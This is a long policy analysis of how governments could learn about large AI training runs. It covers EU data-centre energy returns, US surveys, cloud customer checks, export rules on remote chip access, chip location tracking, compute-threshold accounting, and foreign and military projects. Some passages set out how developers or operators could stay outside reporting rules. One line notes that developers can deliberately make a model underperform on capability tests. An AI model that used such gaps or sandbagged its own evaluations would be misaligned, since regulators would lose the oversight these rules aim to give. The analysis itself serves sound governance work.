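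The share of sites that reported is also a poor guide to how much AI computing the database covers. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 of those chips need nearly 130 megawatts before cooling. The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026) puts the EU's total data centre capacity at 12 gigawatts in 2025. A 100,000-chip cluster would account for about 1 per cent of that capacity but only one site in 2,000. A database with 36 per cent of sites could therefore include the cluster while one with 90 per cent missed it.

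Even a complete set of returns would not show that the cluster is an AI project. The returns cover topics such as electricity, water and waste heat, but operators do not have to state how many AI chips they hold or whether anyone trains models on them. Annual totals can also hide a training run, because a site that draws a steady 30 megawatts all year uses the same electricity as one that trains a model at 60 megawatts for six months and then stands idle. The public sees even less, since the European Commission's dashboard shows only aggregated data.

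That may change slightly. A draft regulation of July 2026 would give each data centre a public label from August 2027, grading its energy and water efficiency from A to G. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) notes that a review due by the end of 2028 would consider indicators of computing equipment performance and partial audits of the returns. Performance figures could help officials identify sites full of AI chips. Data centres that support defence or civil protection would be exempt.

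### American surveys and local paperwork

The United States is still testing how to survey data centres. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, launched three voluntary pilot studies, covering Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC area. It identified 196 companies with data centres in these regions and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one data centre in its region (EIA 2026). A company with twenty data centres in Texas could therefore answer in full by describing only one.

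In a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren, the head of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) called its pilot surveys a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey. A second set of pilots would cover at least three more states. The questions cover annual electricity consumption, the type of data centre, server metrics and any power generated on site, which a utility's records may omit if it never passes through the utility's meter. The server metrics might help officials distinguish AI data centres from others, but officials could not use them to find out who was training which models.

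Even a mandatory survey might be of little use to a regulator. Federal statistical agencies often promise to use the data they collect only for statistics. If the EIA makes that promise here, other agencies could not use a company's answers to investigate that company.

Local paperwork is patchier but arrives earlier. A new data centre usually needs a building permit, a grid connection and often an air permit for its backup generators, and officials may receive the applications a year or more before the first chip arrives. The applications can give the address, the size of the building and the power the developer wants. However, they are spread across many local offices and utilities, and the applicant may be a shell company with an uninformative name. Developers also ask several utilities for power for a project they will build in only one place, so the applications add up to more than will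 be built. A request for 130 megawatts could be for 100,000 H100s or for ordinary business computing, and permit officials have little reason to ask which.

### What a cloud provider can observe

A company that rents out chips knows more about their use than a utility does. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have required US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable AI model. This kind of duty, called *customer identification*, resembles the checks banks make when someone opens an account.

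No final rule appears to have followed. The part on AI training lost its legal basis when President Biden's executive order ended. The identity checks also rested on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, so a later administration could revive the checks more easily. For now, American providers have no general federal duty to tell the government who trains large models on their machines.

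*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Governments already use other private companies this way: airlines check passengers' identities and can refuse to let someone board, and banks keep records that help stop money laundering. Cloud providers could similarly keep the machines secure, record who uses them, verify what developers tell the authorities and, in some cases, cut off a customer who breaks the law.

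Heim and colleagues base their case partly on economics. Building a data centre for advanced AI costs so much that many developers rent instead, and only a few providers can supply enough chips. The rules could be limited to workloads that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so ordinary customers would not notice them. They also wanted to extend the 2024 proposal to domestic customers, since an American company could create the same risks as a foreign one.

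Providers already hold some of the necessary information. They have a customer's billing details and basic technical data on how it uses the hardware. Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours of use, put an upper limit on the computation. Suppose a customer rents 8,000 H100s for 60 days, or about 11.5 million chip-hours:

8,000 × (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × (5.18 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

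At the 16-bit precision behind the rated speed, the chips cannot have performed more than about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision, which raises the limit to about 8 × 10^25. Either way, the customer did not complete a 10^26 FLOP run on these machines. It may have trained one model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because running the chips at 40 per cent of their rated speed would give about 1.6 × 10^25. But it could also have used the same amount of computing to train four separate models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, all below the threshold.

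Network traffic helps to distinguish training a model from running a finished one. During a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data in a regular pattern for weeks. When a company runs a finished model for the public, more traffic passes to and from outside users, and it rises and falls with demand. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably develop methods reliable enough to recognise large training runs and measure their computation without reading the customer's code. They concede that the methods also need to work on customers who try to disguise what they are doing.

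A provider cannot verify which data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Customers have good reasons to refuse, since the code may be their most valuable property. Encryption protects stored files and traffic, and a newer technique, *confidential computing*, also protects data from the machine's owner while the chips process it. The owner can still see how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with further research, the same technique might let customers prove specific facts about a run without revealing the rest.

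These records would be most useful for checking a developer's own figure. If the customer in the example told the European Commission that its model had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the chip-hours would give officials a reason to ask what the other chips had been doing, though they would not prove the figure wrong.

That check is much weaker when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, as they often are at the frontier. Google, for example, trains its models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to internal use as well, so that a company could not avoid them by claiming to have no customer, but the company would then be reporting on itself and its reports would not be independent. They also warn that strict rules in one country could push AI work to another, and that foreign governments may be reluctant to use American cloud services that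 report to the US government.

### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has since used its export controls to create a narrower duty to check customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In October 2023 it barred shipments to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule did not specify whether this covered renting, and BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

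National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and that data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips. Accurate records of chips shipped to a Malaysian address could still contain nothing about the customer using them from Shanghai.

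BIS first responded with guidance in May 2025, warning exporters that they might need a licence if they knew that a buyer would train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), BIS also told exporters to look closely at cloud providers, especially those outside a group of trusted countries. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the suggested precautions, which included visits to data centres and signed statements about how the buyer would use the chips.

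The guidance also advised exporters to treat it as a warning sign if a data centre could not confirm that it had the power, cooling and space to run advanced servers above 10 megawatts. A buyer without enough power for its order may be planning to send the chips elsewhere. Because this was advice about suspicious orders, it did not create a list of data centres above 10 megawatts or require anyone to send one to BIS.

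The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence if they know that chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An operator that already has the chips may also need a licence if it starts serving such customers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

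"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, gives about 750. The total covers all *linked data centres*, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) defines as sites networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay below the threshold by giving a customer 500 H100s in each of two linked buildings.

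The rule should produce a good deal of information about cloud customers, but companies will keep most of it. Exporters must obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether restricted companies own or control them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that if the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. BIS receives licence applications and can investigate particular cases, but it does not routinely get a list of everyone who rents AI chips abroad.

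The US government may get something closer to a list of chips in five countries. Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but companies with US headquarters are exempt if they report regularly. Katten says the recipients must report monthly, while Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips.

Operators that already serve restricted customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Some may hesitate to apply, because BIS maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023, and an application could amount to a confession. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. BIS's power to regulate rented computing is also in some doubt, because it earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would grant it that power. *US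 Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House has passed the bill.

### Following the chips after delivery

An export licence records a planned sale, including the type and number of chips, the buyer, the destination and the declared use. A chipmaker's sales records also cover shipments that needed no licence, including those within the United States, but Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers and distributors, who deliver them to someone else. Both kinds of record can become outdated once the chips arrive, because the owner may resell them, move them or, as in Southeast Asia, leave them in place and rent them out.

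The Chip Security Act is meant to update the records, mainly to stop smuggling. A House committee approved a version of it in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. That version would make the Commerce Department require, within a year of the bill becoming law, a way of verifying that exported AI chips had not gone to a forbidden country. The department could choose from methods including inspections, signed statements from companies and location signals from the chips.

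Location signals work by timing a chip's reply to a message. A trusted computer at a known place sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. If the chip is offline, it sends no reply, and officials would have to find out why.

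Whether this works at scale is disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately assured him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions. The company's conduct has since supported Foster's account. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November that specialist cloud customers abroad must run Fleet Intelligence, a program that can show US auditors where the processors are.

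A tracking system could also fail for reasons other than feasibility. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a location feature would give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill describes inspections as "periodic" rather than random, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors come. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because an owner given long notice can control most of what inspectors learn.

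By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but not yet law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) described growing momentum in November for adding it to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chips and China. According to Eastland, the sponsors secured the last approval they needed from congressional leaders on 3 December. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century. One of the two other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions against remote access by Chinese companies and might settle some of the doubt about BIS's authority.

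If the Chip Security Act becomes law, officials may be able to confirm that a chip is still in Johor and has not gone to Shenzhen. They could not learn from its location who was using it or whether it was training a model. The act would cover only chips that leave the United States. Malaysia plans something more like a register of computing. Its trade minister said in November, according to The Vanguard USA, that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and their power use.

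### How large a site has to be

Each of these rules measures size differently. Converting their thresholds into numbers of H100s shows how widely the thresholds vary. The times below assume that a site achieves 40 per cent of its rated speed, slightly less than the European Commission assumes in its sample calculations.

| Threshold | Approximate number of H100s | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
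|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kilowatts (EU energy returns) | 400 | 2 years | 20 years |
| 12 million TPP (US rule on remote access) | 750 | 13 months | 11 years |
| 10 megawatts (US guidance of 2025) | 8,000 | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 10^20 FLOP/s (2024 Commerce proposal) | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

The EU's reporting threshold is low enough to include any single site that could finish a large computing run in a reasonable time. However, most eligible operators did not report in the first round, and the reports contain too little about computing. The US Commerce Department's abandoned proposal would have collected detailed information about AI, but only from owners of enormous clusters.

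At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster rated at 10^20 FLOP/s completes 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. A cluster half that size takes about 58 days, which is an ordinary length for a large training run, but it would have been well below the reporting threshold. Officials checking the developer's report of the run against a list of clusters would not have found the site.

To list every cluster that could complete such a run within a year, an authority would have to lower the threshold to about 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, a twelfth of the proposed figure. H100s with that capacity would draw close to 10 megawatts. The list would include many sites that never train a large model, and the power figure would need regular revision because newer chips perform more operations per watt.

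An American company can currently stay out of nearly all these records without trying. Suppose a company in Texas buys 50,000 H100s from an American server maker and installs them in its own building. It needs no export licence, rents from no cloud provider and can decline to answer the EIA's pilot survey. Its utility knows the building can draw more than 60 megawatts. The company could train a model with 10^26 FLOP there in 58 days, and the training run need not appear in any federal record on data centres, chips or cloud customers.

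## Why can a large training run go unreported when nobody hides it?

The Texas company would stay out of the federal hardware records by doing ordinary business. A developer can also leave a training run unreported, despite the reporting laws, without trying to hide it. It may count the computation differently from the regulator, train an equally capable model with less of it, or never put the model on sale.

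### What goes into the total

Developers build a model in stages. They first *pre-train* it on a huge body of data, which usually takes most of the computation. They then *fine-tune* it on smaller sets of examples, often with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some of the data may be *synthetic*, or generated by a model. In *distillation*, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger.

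Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions. California's definition is much shorter. The original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications count toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

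| Part of the project | Computation (10^25 FLOP) | EU guidelines | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 | Count | Count |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | 1.8 | Count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | 2.5 | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to score answers | 0.2 | Leave out | Not mentioned |
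| Training the teacher model | 20.0 | Leave out | Not mentioned |

The EU total is 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP. In California, a developer that counts only the computation listed in the definition gets 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP and concludes that it has not trained a frontier model. If it also counts the computation for the synthetic data, it is over the threshold. A developer could honestly read the definition either way. The whole project used more than three times as much computation as either total.

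At a tenth of the size, the same project would only just exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. The EU guidelines also exclude publicly accessible synthetic data from the total, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. If the developer had downloaded public synthetic data instead of generating its own, the total would be 8.5 × 10^24 and it would have nothing to notify, even if the model were just as capable.

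The Commission leaves out failed experiments because they improve a model only through what the staff learn from them. But if a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, the work up to that copy presumably counts, because it shaped the final parameters. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises similar exclusions recommended by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It argues that leaving out discarded branches of training would let developers strategically omit much of their work. A developer who followed the rule without any such strategy would omit the same work.

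In reinforcement learning, the choice of counting rule can greatly change the reported total. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on it took about 10^11. A developer that counted only the training step would report less than 0.2 per cent of the computation. The study recommends counting both, and the Commission's general rule appears to do so.

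In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the computation used in pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent. The following year, R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used roughly 20 per cent of its training computation after pre-training. In a 2025 study, Heim and his co-authors acknowledged that they would probably not have anticipated this shift a year earlier.

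Developers that agree on what to count may still get different totals, depending on whether they start from the model's size and data or from chip-hours. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of such estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. One method might therefore give 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.3 × 10^25, on opposite sides of the EU threshold. The Commission lets developers choose either method. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and use the geometric mean, which here is about 1.1 × 10^25.

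### When another company modifies the model

If the original developer keeps training its model, the new computation adds to the old total. But if another company modifies the model, under the European Commission's rough test that company becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

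Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it for anyone to download. A second company then adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which is 31 per cent of the original. Training the resulting model took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but under the Commission's test neither company has to notify, although a single company that did both steps would.

The one-third threshold may also be too high to include some important modifications. DeepSeek's 20 per cent of the total equals 25 per cent of the computation before it. A company that did the same to someone else's model would be below the threshold, even if it had greatly improved the model's reasoning. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet its test and that it may revise the approach.

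A similar gap can arise in California for a different reason. California counts the original training run toward a model's total, so a company that adds 10^25 operations to another developer's model of 9.5 × 10^25 has produced a frontier model. But California's definition of a frontier developer is almost identical to New York's, which is based on the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. The company that added to the model used only a tenth of the required amount, so the model may have no frontier developer to report it.

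SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was clearer on this point. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model. Anyone modifying a model could have checked from their own records whether they had reached that threshold, though most modifications use far fewer operations.

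### The same ability with less computation

Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the computation needed for a given ability. The model in the earlier example took 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP. If the requirement falls threefold each year, an equally capable model two years later needs:

2.25 × 10^25 ÷ 3² = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a quarter of the EU's notification threshold and a fortieth of the one in California and New York. The EU would still class it as a general-purpose model, for which the Commission's guideline is 10^23 FLOP, but its developer would not have to notify anyone of a large run. With a sixfold annual fall, the figure is:

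2.25 × 10^25 ÷ 6² ≈ 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP

At half their rated speed, 1,000 H100 chips could finish the first run in about 58 days and the second in about 15. The original run would have needed 10,000 chips for 53 days. Training an equally capable model would fall below the EU threshold after about nine months at the slower rate, or five and a half months at the faster one.

Both rates are uncertain. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, which is a fall by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to an annual fall by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3, so the sixfold rate is slightly outside it. The two-year requirement could then be anywhere from 8 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below 10^25. But they measured how well models predict text,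 and the computation needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly.

The largest training runs keep growing, by about four times a year according to Heim and Koessler. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (90 per cent intervals). The forecast does not cover models that have the same abilities but use less computation.

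With a fixed threshold, officials may therefore have to process hundreds of notices about ordinary large models while a smaller, more efficient one goes unreported.

Erben and colleagues think the right threshold depends on what officials want to know. A regulator that wants to see what is coming next needs to see only the largest runs, so it should raise its threshold over time, while one that wants to see every model with a certain ability has to keep lowering it. They prefer the first aim and recommend 10^26 for the EU, because they think 10^25 includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

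Another possibility is to set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known run. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify, a manageable number. But somebody has to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model in the example would have been exempt from the start.

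Erben and colleagues reply that the EU's threshold need not cover smaller models, because the Commission can designate a capable model regardless of its training compute. This is a good answer for models that many people can test, but the Commission would first have to learn that an unreleased model existed.

### Ability gained after training

A model can also become more capable without another large run. Its users may connect it to a web browser or a program that runs code, or let it spend more computation on each answer, such as by trying a problem a hundred times and keeping the best attempt. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training, including fine-tuning, can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP might then perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The lower end of that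 range is well above the EU threshold, and the upper end is also above the American state thresholds.

A small amount of extra training can improve a model substantially. In one case that Erben and colleagues describe, fine-tuning a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data raised its score on a standard test of school mathematics from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent as much computation as the original training. Such gains may not carry over to other skills, and the study notes that small models seem to reason less flexibly across subjects.

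The study argues that the training threshold should exclude computation from techniques applied when a model is used, because the people who deploy the model mostly control it. The study would count that computation if the developer used the same techniques during training. The exclusion is fair to developers, who can't predict every tool a customer will add, but it means the register may describe a much weaker system than the one people are using.

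### Models that nobody sells

Under the EU's AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market, which it can do without selling it. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if it is used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained a large general-purpose model and used it to decide which Europeans to lend to would therefore probably be covered by the Act.

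A model that helps a company's engineers design its next model is harder to classify. It may contribute to a later product without being essential to any current service, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could reasonably conclude that it does not have to report the model. Charnock and colleagues were concerned about this use of highly capable models.

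Distillation can further separate an internal model from the products based on it. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the United States and uses it only for research. It then trains a student on the teacher's outputs and sells the student in Europe. Generating those outputs and training the student takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP in total. The student is below the EU threshold because the guidelines exclude the computation used to train the teacher. If the teacher was never on the EU market, the Commission may receive no notice of either model.

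The American state laws cover this case better, because a company can become a frontier developer by training a model, whether or not it sells the model. California and New York might then learn of the teacher model from a large developer's quarterly summary.

Even a company that intends to sell a model may have trouble saying when it knew that the run would be large enough to report. Erben and colleagues think the best time to notify is when the developer commits the chips and settles the training plan. Different passages of their study put this anywhere from a few days to four weeks before training starts. Some developers may no longer have such a moment if they update a model continuously instead of planning one large run.

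For example, a company might finish a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP in January and then spend 2 × 10^23 on updates every month. The eleventh update takes the total over the 10^25 threshold. The Commission expects developers to monitor the total throughout a model's life, but each update is only 2.5 per cent of the original run, so a developer that doesn't keep a running total will mistake the eleventh for ordinary maintenance.

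### A figure with little to check it against

An authority will have difficulty finding a developer's honest mistake. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that the EU, US and UK approaches have all relied on developers' own figures. None has set up an independent technical way to check those figures or to confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

Outside researchers can sometimes estimate a model's training compute from what its developer publishes. Meta published the size of its largest Llama 3 model, 405 billion parameters, and the amount of text it was trained on, about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens, and then by six, gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The developers of most leading closed models publish neither figure, nor how many chips they used and for how long. No outside group appears to have published an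 estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, so an official who receives a filing for one has no public figure to compare it with.

Erben and colleagues suggest estimating the computation a model probably needed from its test scores. This could reveal a wildly implausible filing, but it depends on knowing how efficient training has become. After two years, estimates for the same model based on the threefold and sixfold annual rates differ by a factor of four. A surprisingly good score could mean that the developer undercounted its computation or found a better training method.

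The study would also treat a gap of more than tenfold between a developer's two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. But a much smaller mistake can keep a model off the list. If a developer's true total is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and it reports half of that in good faith, the reported figure falls below the threshold and does not look strange.

### What the defence of thresholds answers

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter on practical grounds. They accept that training compute is a very crude measure of risk, but it is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training. Developers also have less to gain from cutting compute to stay under a threshold, because for a given method, less compute produces a weaker model. Heim and Koessler compare compute thresholds to the EU's test for very large online platforms, which requires platforms with at least 45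 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks.

The defence holds against the complaint that the list includes too many harmless models, provided that officials can clear them quickly. It also partly resolves the accounting problem. If the largest runs grow fourfold each year, a 1.4-fold difference between two accounting methods equals about three months of growth. No plausible method would bring a planned run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP below 10^26. The method matters for runs near the threshold, including some by companies that have never had to report before.

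The defence is much weaker for efficient models and for abilities that people add later. Heim and Koessler would deal with these by updating the threshold and by testing each model's full capabilities, including what fine-tuning and other improvements can bring out. But those tests apply only to models above the threshold, so they can identify a harmless model that was included by mistake but not a dangerous one that was left out.

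Unsold models go unreported for a different reason, which is the scope of the law rather than its use of computation as a measure. A rule that applied as soon as training began would cover them without changing the threshold.

### Other ways to choose what to report

A capability test would address the drift, since a model that could help design a pathogen would qualify however little computation it took to train. But nobody can run the test before the model exists, so a capability trigger alone would miss every run still under way. It would also miss skills that the testers failed to bring out. Erben and colleagues warn that developers can deliberately make a model underperform, but an honest tester with poor questions may also underestimate what a model can do.

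Spending is easier to understand than FLOP, but the spending needed for a given capability falls faster than the FLOP needed. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, so the example model would cost $16 million to train. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that computation becomes about 1.35 times cheaper every year. Combined with a threefold annual fall in the computation needed, this would cut the cost of an equally capable model to about $1 million in two years. Companies would also have to agree on whether to count salaries and experiments.

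According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 1047 would have covered a newly trained model only if its training exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million at average cloud prices. At Heim and Koessler's price, which they call optimistic, 10^26 operations cost only $70 million, so a run could have exceeded the compute threshold without being covered. The cost condition would have exempted larger and larger runs as prices fell.

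California's law already has a company-size test, based on revenue, which PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* summarises. It applies in addition to the compute threshold, so it can only reduce the number of companies with the extra duties. If size were a trigger on its own, a large company would also have to report its internal and distilled models. A well-funded start-up with few sales would still be exempt.

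A law could combine these approaches by requiring any company that has ever trained a model above 10^26 operations to list all its later models above, say, 10^24. The law would cover both the teacher and the student in the earlier example, and most of the efficient models from established developers. It would not cover a model of the same ability that a newcomer trained on 1,000 rented chips. Officials might first hear of that company when someone tested its finished model.

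## What happens when the computing is foreign, governmental or concealed?

A newcomer with 1,000 rented chips may also be in another country, work for a defence ministry or use smuggled chips. A better threshold would not help with these projects, because the law either does not apply to them or depends on a report from someone who has already broken another law.

### Whom the European and American rules reach

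The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models placed on the EU market, wherever their developers are based. A company in Hangzhou or San Francisco has the same duties as one in Paris, and must normally also appoint a representative in the EU to answer to regulators. The European Commission's guidelines count offering a model for free download from a public repository as placing it on the market, so the Act covers many Chinese models whose developers have no European office.

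A foreign developer that trains a model and uses it only in its home country has no obligations to the Commission, wherever the machines are. If a Japanese company rents 10,000 chips in Finland, trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it only in Japan, it need not notify the Commission, even though the run took place inside the EU and used twice the threshold. The Finnish data centre still files its yearly energy return, but that covers electricity use and doesn't identify the customer.

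Some developers deliberately stay out of the EU market. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, does not license its Hunyuan models for use in the EU, the UK or South Korea. If a European firm built one into a product anyway, the guidelines would treat that firm as the model's provider, with the duties that follow, even though it had no part in the training and may know little about it.

New York's law also covers development inside the state, so a foreign company that trained on rented machines there could be covered even if it had no customers in New York. California's definition of a frontier developer does not mention nationality, but the state could enforce its law only against a company with some connection to California, such as staff or customers there. A Chinese company without such a connection could safely ignore the law.

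| Where a Chinese company trains | Where it offers the model | Who must hear about the run |
|---|---|---|
| China | Public service in China | Nobody; the internet regulator receives a filing about the service |
| China | Also in the EU | European Commission, if training exceeds 10^25 FLOP |
| China | Nowhere; internal use only | Nobody |
| Rented chips in Malaysia | Public service in China | Nobody; the chips may need a US export licence |
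| Rented chips in New York | Public service in China | Nobody beforehand; the company registers if it is a large frontier developer |

Fortune (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, intending to build AI models there on advanced Nvidia chips and take the models back to China. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, and it evidently had no register in which to look up the project.

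### What Chinese developers choose to publish

Several Chinese developers publish more about their training than the leading American companies do, although no law on training runs makes them. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, a model of December 2024, gives 671 billion parameters, of which the model uses 37 billion on each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. For a model of this type, the P in the compute formula is the number of parameters in use:

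C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's notification threshold. DeepSeek also published the chip-hours, about 2.8 million on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At the chip's rated 16-bit speed, those hours allow at most 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The first figure therefore implies that the chips ran at about a third of their rated speed, which is plausible. The two figures support each other, but both come from DeepSeek, and the chip-hours leave out earlier research and experiments.

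The same formula gives about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 3 × 10^24 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, both from 2025. By their developers' own figures, none of the three models would require a notice to the European Commission, and all are far below the US state thresholds. Newer models may well be larger.

Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but has to take the developer's word for the number of training tokens. Developers can also publish less about models they do not release. Alibaba said that Qwen3-Max, which it did not release for download, had more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. It did not say how many parameters the model uses for each token. If that number is above about 46 billion, the model exceeds the EU threshold.

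### Governments' own projects

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The exemption refers to systems and does not mention general-purpose models, so lawyers could argue over whether it covers a model that a contractor trains for an army. But a ministry that trains a model and keeps it is probably not placing it on the market, so the Act's rules for such models would not apply anyway. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, also excludes national defence.

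U.S. states cannot regulate the federal government's own operations, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. But the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and a list of uses would include little about training runs anyway.

A register may include a commercial model and omit its military version. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that it had built versions of its Claude models for US national security customers. The public knows about them because the company chose to announce them. If such a version needed little extra training, the commercial model's entry is still a rough guide to what that version can do. If an agency trained its own model from scratch, the register would have no entry for it or for a related model.

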